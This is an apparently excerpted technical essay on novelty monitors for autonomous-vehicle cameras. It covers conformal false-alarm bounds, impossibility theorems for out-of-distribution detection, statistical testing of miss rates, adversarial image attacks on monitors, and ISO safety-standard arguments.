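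The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged images in a batch. It works even though all the images are compared with the same calibration set, if the familiar images are independent. It could suit a team that reviews recorded frames, but 500 calibration images are too few. In an hour of recording, about 72 familiar frames will score above every calibration image. Even if the hour also contains 36 unfamiliar frames and all of them score that high, the procedure will flag none of these frames unless the team accepts that two thirds of its flags will be false.

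### Correlated frames and changing seasons

Suppose the 500 calibration images are consecutive frames from 50 seconds of video. Their scores will be close together, and a frame from another ordinary street could easily score above them all. The exchangeability assumption therefore fails, and the engineer effectively has one calibration example.

Treating each drive as a single example fixes this. The engineer records $n$ one-hour drives, chosen at random from the same mix of routes and times as future drives, and notes the highest score in each. The monitor then flags a frame only if it scores above all $n$ of these maxima. By the same ranking argument, the chance that a new drive in familiar conditions contains any false alarm is at most $1/(n+1)$, or 1% for 99 drives, however similar the frames within a drive are. But the threshold is very high, because it equals the highest score in about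 3.6 million frames, and many hazards may score below it.

Seasons break the assumption in another way. Take a calibration set of 450 dry streets and 50 wet ones, with a threshold that flags 10 of the dry images and 15 of the wet ones, or 5% overall. If half of the frames in autumn show wet streets, the false alarm rate becomes

$$0.5 \cdot \frac{10}{450} + 0.5 \cdot \frac{15}{50} \approx 16\%$$

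which is about 5,800 false alarms an hour.

If engineers know how the mix has changed, they can weight the calibration images to match. *ConfHit* (2026) credits Tibshirani and colleagues with extending conformal p-values to covariate shift. With weight $w_i$ for calibration image $i$ and $w$ for the new frame, the p-value becomes

$$p = \frac{w + \sum_{i\,:\,s_i \ge s} w_i}{w + \sum_i w_i}$$

Each weight is how common such images are now divided by how common they were in the calibration set, which gives 5 for wet streets and about 0.56 for dry ones. Weighting reduces the information in the 500 images to that of about 180 equally weighted ones. The bound is exact only if the weights are exact, and on the road they have to be estimated.

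Reweighting the calibration set can't account for snow if the set contains none. Arguably it shouldn't, because if the reference set has no snow either, an alarm in snow is correct and the bound on false alarms doesn't apply to it. Recalibrating on last month's drives would adjust the threshold as the seasons change, but any unfamiliar scenes in those drives would raise it.

### Why misses have no such bound

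The ranking argument relies on comparing a new familiar frame with others from the same source, but the engineer usually has no such others for an unfamiliar frame. With 99 photographs of crates, the engineer could set the threshold just below the lowest crate score, and the monitor would miss on average at most 1% of further crates from the same source. That threshold would give no guarantee for a mattress. Kapoor and colleagues likewise calibrate on images of things they have examples of, and their guarantee assumes that new images follow the same distribution as those examples.

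The encoder sets another limit. Two images with identical feature vectors always get the same score, and a similar limit applies when only some of the features overlap. Suppose that a share $c$ of unfamiliar images have feature vectors distributed exactly like those of familiar images. Any score flags these at the false alarm rate $f$, so the share $d$ of unfamiliar images that the monitor flags satisfies

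$$d \le cf + (1-c)$$

If $c$ is a quarter and $f$ is 5%, no monitor built on those features can flag more than about 76% of the unfamiliar images. A better score or a larger reference set can't raise that limit. *Dense Out-of-Distribution Detection by Robust Learning on Synthetic Negative Data* calls this problem feature collapse and notes that training on unfamiliar examples can reduce it. But the monitor was supposed to work without the knowledge of unfamiliar scenes that such training provides.

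Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, prove that every score of a single image, even one based on perfect knowledge of the familiar distribution, detects some unfamiliar distributions no better than chance. They assume only that different images can share a score. Their proof constructs an unfamiliar distribution by changing which images produce each score while keeping each score as common as in the familiar distribution. For example, suppose familiar driving yields six kinds of image equally often, and the monitor gives two kinds a score of 0.1, two kinds 0.2 and two kinds 0.3. A source that yields only one kind from each pair, again equally often, is a different distribution, but it produces each score just as often.

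The theorem rules out a detector that works against every possible alternative. It doesn't show that crates are undetectable, because every image in this example is one that ordinary driving also produces. The same problem arises in practice when a camera freezes on an ordinary frame. A monitor that judges one image at a time can't detect the fault because the frozen image still looks familiar, but a simple comparison of successive frames would detect it.

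Zhang and colleagues also explain that if no image can come from both the familiar and the unfamiliar source, the true density separates them perfectly, since it is zero for every unfamiliar image. If some images can come from both, every detector has some chance of error. The theorem doesn't establish how large that chance is, and it may be negligible.

### Assumptions that make detection possible

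Other theorems concern what a detector can learn from familiar examples. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, extend their 2022 conference paper. They fix a class of possible detectors and a collection of pairs, each with one familiar and one unfamiliar distribution. Detection is learnable if some training procedure, given only familiar images, approaches the performance of the best detector in the class as the number of images grows. A single rate of improvement must hold for every pair in the collection.

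If familiar and unfamiliar images can come from any possible pair of sources, detection is not learnable for any nontrivial class of models, because the two sources may overlap. When the same image could come from either source, the best decision depends on how common unfamiliar images are, which can't be determined from familiar examples.

Even without overlap between familiar and novel inputs, detection is unlearnable if the class of detectors has a finite VC dimension and some detector in it can accept infinitely many inputs as familiar. The VC dimension is the largest number of points that a class can label in every possible way, and it is finite for ordinary neural networks of fixed size. Fang and colleagues show that for fully connected networks, detection without overlap is learnable if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite.

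Digital images meet that condition. A Cityscapes image consists of about 6.3 million values with 256 levels each, so the number of possible images is finite, though it is about 15 million digits long. This helps little in practice, because being learnable only means that the error eventually shrinks. In the worst case, a detector would need examples of nearly every familiar image it might encounter.

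A more useful result applies when there are only finitely many familiar distributions, which could describe a vehicle with one fixed reference set. If the inputs are bounded, detection is learnable exactly when, for each familiar distribution, a single detector can come as close as desired to the best possible result on familiar images and on every unfamiliar distribution paired with that distribution. Whether real streets meet this condition is an empirical question. Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect one algorithm to work everywhere.

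Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, are more optimistic. They relax the definition so that the number of images needed may differ from one pair of distributions to another. Excluding overlap is still not enough, since any finite reference set leaves gaps and some allowed distribution could place unfamiliar images in them. But detection becomes learnable under either of two further assumptions:

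- Every unfamiliar input lies more than a fixed distance $\tau$ from every familiar one.
- The familiar or the unfamiliar distribution has a density that varies smoothly, with a known limit on how fast it can change.

Under the fixed-distance assumption, the procedure amounts to accepting an input if it lies within $\tau$ of some reference input, which is the nearest-neighbour score with $k = 1$ and a threshold of $\tau$. The miss rate is then zero from the start, and false alarms decline as the reference set fills the familiar region. When the familiar region has a limited diameter, a single bound on the number of images holds for all pairs. Feature vectors of length 1 meet this requirement because no two are more than 2 apart.

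The number of reference images needed may still be enormous. Suppose the familiar vectors fill a cube with sides of 0.3 and $\tau$ is 0.1. Covering the cube with balls of radius 0.1 takes at least 23,000 reference images in ten dimensions and about 135 billion in twenty. The 2,975 images of Cityscapes could suffice only if street scenes vary along very few directions.

The gap is also doubtful. A crate can move the average of an image's patch vectors by at most about 0.003, so a monitor that uses this average would need a $\tau$ smaller than that. Scoring each patch separately is more likely to leave a real gap. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors may work in practice because real data and benchmarks have convenient properties that the worst case lacks. That's plausible, but a safety guarantee would require verifying those properties for the scenes that matter.

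### The same images in different coordinates

Monitors that use normalizing flows or Gaussian mixtures treat low density as a sign of novelty. *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2020) shows that even the exact density isn't enough to determine which images are unfamiliar, because density depends on the coordinates used to describe the images.

Suppose an encoder produces one feature $x$ between 0 and 1, and familiar images have density $2x$. A second encoder produces $x^2$ and a third produces $x^4$. All three features carry the same information, because $x$ can be computed from either $x^2$ or $x^4$. The change-of-variables formula, which flows also use, gives the density in a new coordinate as the old density divided by the slope of the new coordinate with respect to the old one.

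| Coordinate | Density, written in terms of $x$ | Image at $x = 0.1$ | Image at $x = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x$ | $2x$ | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| $x^2$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $x^4$ | $1/(2x^2)$ | 50 | 0.62 |

With the coordinate $x$, the image at 0.1 looks more novel than the one at 0.9. With $x^2$ they look equally novel, and with $x^4$ the image at 0.9 looks more novel. If the threshold flags 5% of familiar images, a monitor that uses $x$ flags those below 0.22, while one that uses $x^4$ flags those above 0.97. Both monitors satisfy the bound on false alarms, even though they flag opposite ends of the range.

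Le Lan and Dinh prove that an invertible change of coordinates can make the density rank images in almost any order. Their proof assumes continuous features whose density is positive everywhere in a convex region. With two or more features, a change of coordinates can even swap the densities of two images without changing the overall distribution. Training an encoder to produce features with a standard Gaussian distribution therefore wouldn't solve the problem. Distances also depend on the coordinates, so nearest-neighbour methods have a similar weakness.

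A pretrained encoder may well supply useful coordinates, and the better benchmark results suggest that some do for some kinds of novelty. But the density calculation can't show that an encoder's coordinates are suitable, so establishing that requires tests or prior knowledge about the anomalies.

Dividing the familiar density by a background density, which is a guess at how unfamiliar images are distributed, removes the dependence on the coordinate system. If the background is uniform in $x$, the ratio is 0.2 for the image at 0.1 and 1.8 for the image at 0.9. In the coordinate $x^4$, the background densities become 250 and 0.34, but the ratios stay the same. PixOOD's score for road obstacles uses a ratio of this kind. However, an engineer has to choose the background, and a poor choice can make a hazard look familiar in every coordinate system.

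Le Lan and Dinh disagree with Zhang and colleagues about why flows trained on pixels assign higher density to house numbers than to the animals and vehicles they were trained on. Zhang and colleagues argue that the two kinds of picture don't overlap, so the true density of house numbers is zero and the flow has estimated it badly. Le Lan and Dinh reply that even slight Gaussian noise makes every pixel pattern possible, which removes any strict separation. Both explanations apply to a driving monitor, because it has to estimate a density from few images and in coordinates that nobody chose for the purpose.

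### What testing for misses can show

Testing can bound the miss rate for a stated kind of scene. If a monitor misses a share $m$ of such scenes, the chance that it catches $n$ independent ones in a row is $(1-m)^n$. To support a miss rate under 1% with 95% confidence, that chance must be at most 5% when $m$ is 1%:

$$0.99^n \le 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.99} \approx 298.1$$

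So 299 scenes without a miss are enough. If the monitor misses one scene, the test needs 473 to support the same claim, and with two misses it needs 628. Stricter claims without any miss take about ten times as many scenes for each further factor of ten:

| Miss rate to rule out, with 95% confidence | Scenes needed without a miss |
|---|---|
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

The best monitor in the benchmark by Keser and colleagues would almost certainly fail such a test. It missed 16% of the Lost and Found images, and a monitor with that miss rate has practically no chance of flagging 299 independent scenes in a row.

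Scenes have to be independent, so 299 frames of the same crate count roughly as one scene. They also have to be a random sample of the scenes that the claim covers. Photographs of 299 crates on dry roads in Germany give statistical support for a claim about crates in those conditions, but not for one about mattresses or about crates at night.

A monitor can pass a test on a varied sample and still miss every instance of a particular hazard. Suppose it misses all fallen power lines, which appear in one in 200 unfamiliar scenes. The chance that 299 random scenes include none is $0.995^{299}$, or about 22%. In that case the monitor would pass, and correctly so, because its overall miss rate is only 0.5%. Engineers who are worried about power lines have to test for them separately, but they can't do this for hazards they haven't thought of.

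### Deliberate changes to the image

An attacker who can alter the pixels directly can generally defeat a monitor of this kind with changes too small for a person to notice. The encoder and the usual scores are differentiable, so anyone who has the weights can compute whether raising or lowering a pixel value would reduce the novelty score. If $g_i$ is the slope of the score for value $i$, and each value may change by at most $\epsilon$, the best attack lowers the score by about

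$$\epsilon \sum_i |g_i|$$

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If the score's slopes with respect to these values average 0.0001 in size, changing each value by 1% of the brightness range, in whichever direction lowers the score, reduces it by about 0.15. That could be enough to hide a crate from a monitor that uses cosine similarity, since street images often differ by less than that. Random noise of the same strength would change the score by only about 0.0004, because most of its effects cancel out. A monitor that tolerates random noise can therefore still be easy to fool deliberately.

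Foundation models make it easier to attack a monitor so that a novel scene looks familiar, because anyone can download the weights of CLIP or DINOv2. Keeping the driving network secret doesn't protect a monitor whose encoder is public. The same kind of attack can also make an ordinary street look novel, which could stop a car for no reason.

An attacker at the roadside has a harder job, because a poster or sticker covers only part of the image and its effect has to survive changes in distance, angle and light. None of the benchmark's twelve tests includes a deliberate attack, so the results don't show how much effort this would take. The conformal bound doesn't apply either, because an image chosen by an attacker is no longer exchangeable with the calibration set.

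Training the encoder on attacked images usually makes attacks harder but doesn't rule them out. In principle, engineers can prove a limit on how far an attack can move the score. If they show that the score never changes by more than $L$ times the change in the pixels, an attack of size $\epsilon$ can't move it by more than $L\epsilon$. For large transformers, though, the smallest provable $L$ is usually far too high to be useful.

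### The monitor in a safety argument

Safety standards require evidence that the remaining risk is acceptably low, not proof that no unknown hazards remain. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise although nothing in the vehicle is broken, for example when a camera system classifies a crate as road surface. Faults such as a broken cable fall under a different standard, ISO 26262. ISO 21448 sorts scenarios by whether the developers know about them and whether they are hazardous. Developers reduce the risk from known hazardous scenarios by changing the design, restricting where the system may operate, and testing. They look for unknown ones through varied road tests and simulation, and keep watching for them after release.

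ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers AI in road vehicles. Under it, developers must derive safety requirements for a machine-learning component from those of the vehicle, and justify that the training and test data suit the intended conditions. They must then test the component against its requirements and present the evidence in a structured argument. After release, they must check that the assumptions behind the argument still hold. A novelty monitor can contribute to that argument, but ISO/PAS 8800 does not require any particular technique.

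Dario and colleagues describe safety monitors as fault-tolerance mechanisms, which keep a system safe when part of it goes wrong. Traditional monitors check properties that experts derive from a hazard analysis, such as a minimum distance to the car ahead. A novelty score has no such direct meaning. Nobody can derive a limit of 0.4 on a feature distance from the danger of hitting a crate, so the safety argument needs measurements that connect the score to the danger.

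A made-up calculation shows how much a monitor might add. Suppose a vehicle meets an unfamiliar scene that would cause a dangerous failure once every 1,000 hours. If the monitor catches 84% of such scenes in time and the vehicle's response then works in 90% of cases, the share that remains dangerous is

$$1 - 0.84 \cdot 0.90 \approx 0.24$$

which is one failure in about 4,100 hours. That is a worthwhile reduction, but if the target is one in a million hours, nearly all of the improvement has to come from elsewhere. The 84% must also hold for the scenes on which the driving network fails, and these may be the ones that the monitor tends to miss.

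Needless braking is also a risk, so the argument must include a limit on false alarms. The conformal bound is useful here, especially the version that treats each whole drive as one example. A manufacturer could claim that at most 1% of drives in the tested conditions will contain a false alarm, and state how the drives supporting that claim were sampled.

After release, developers can use recorded alarms to find unknown scenarios, but the absence of an alarm is only weak evidence that a scene was familiar. If one frame in 1,000 is unfamiliar and the monitor misses 16% of those, about one unflagged frame in 6,000 is unfamiliar. To find what the monitor misses, engineers therefore also have to check a random sample of the frames it accepted.
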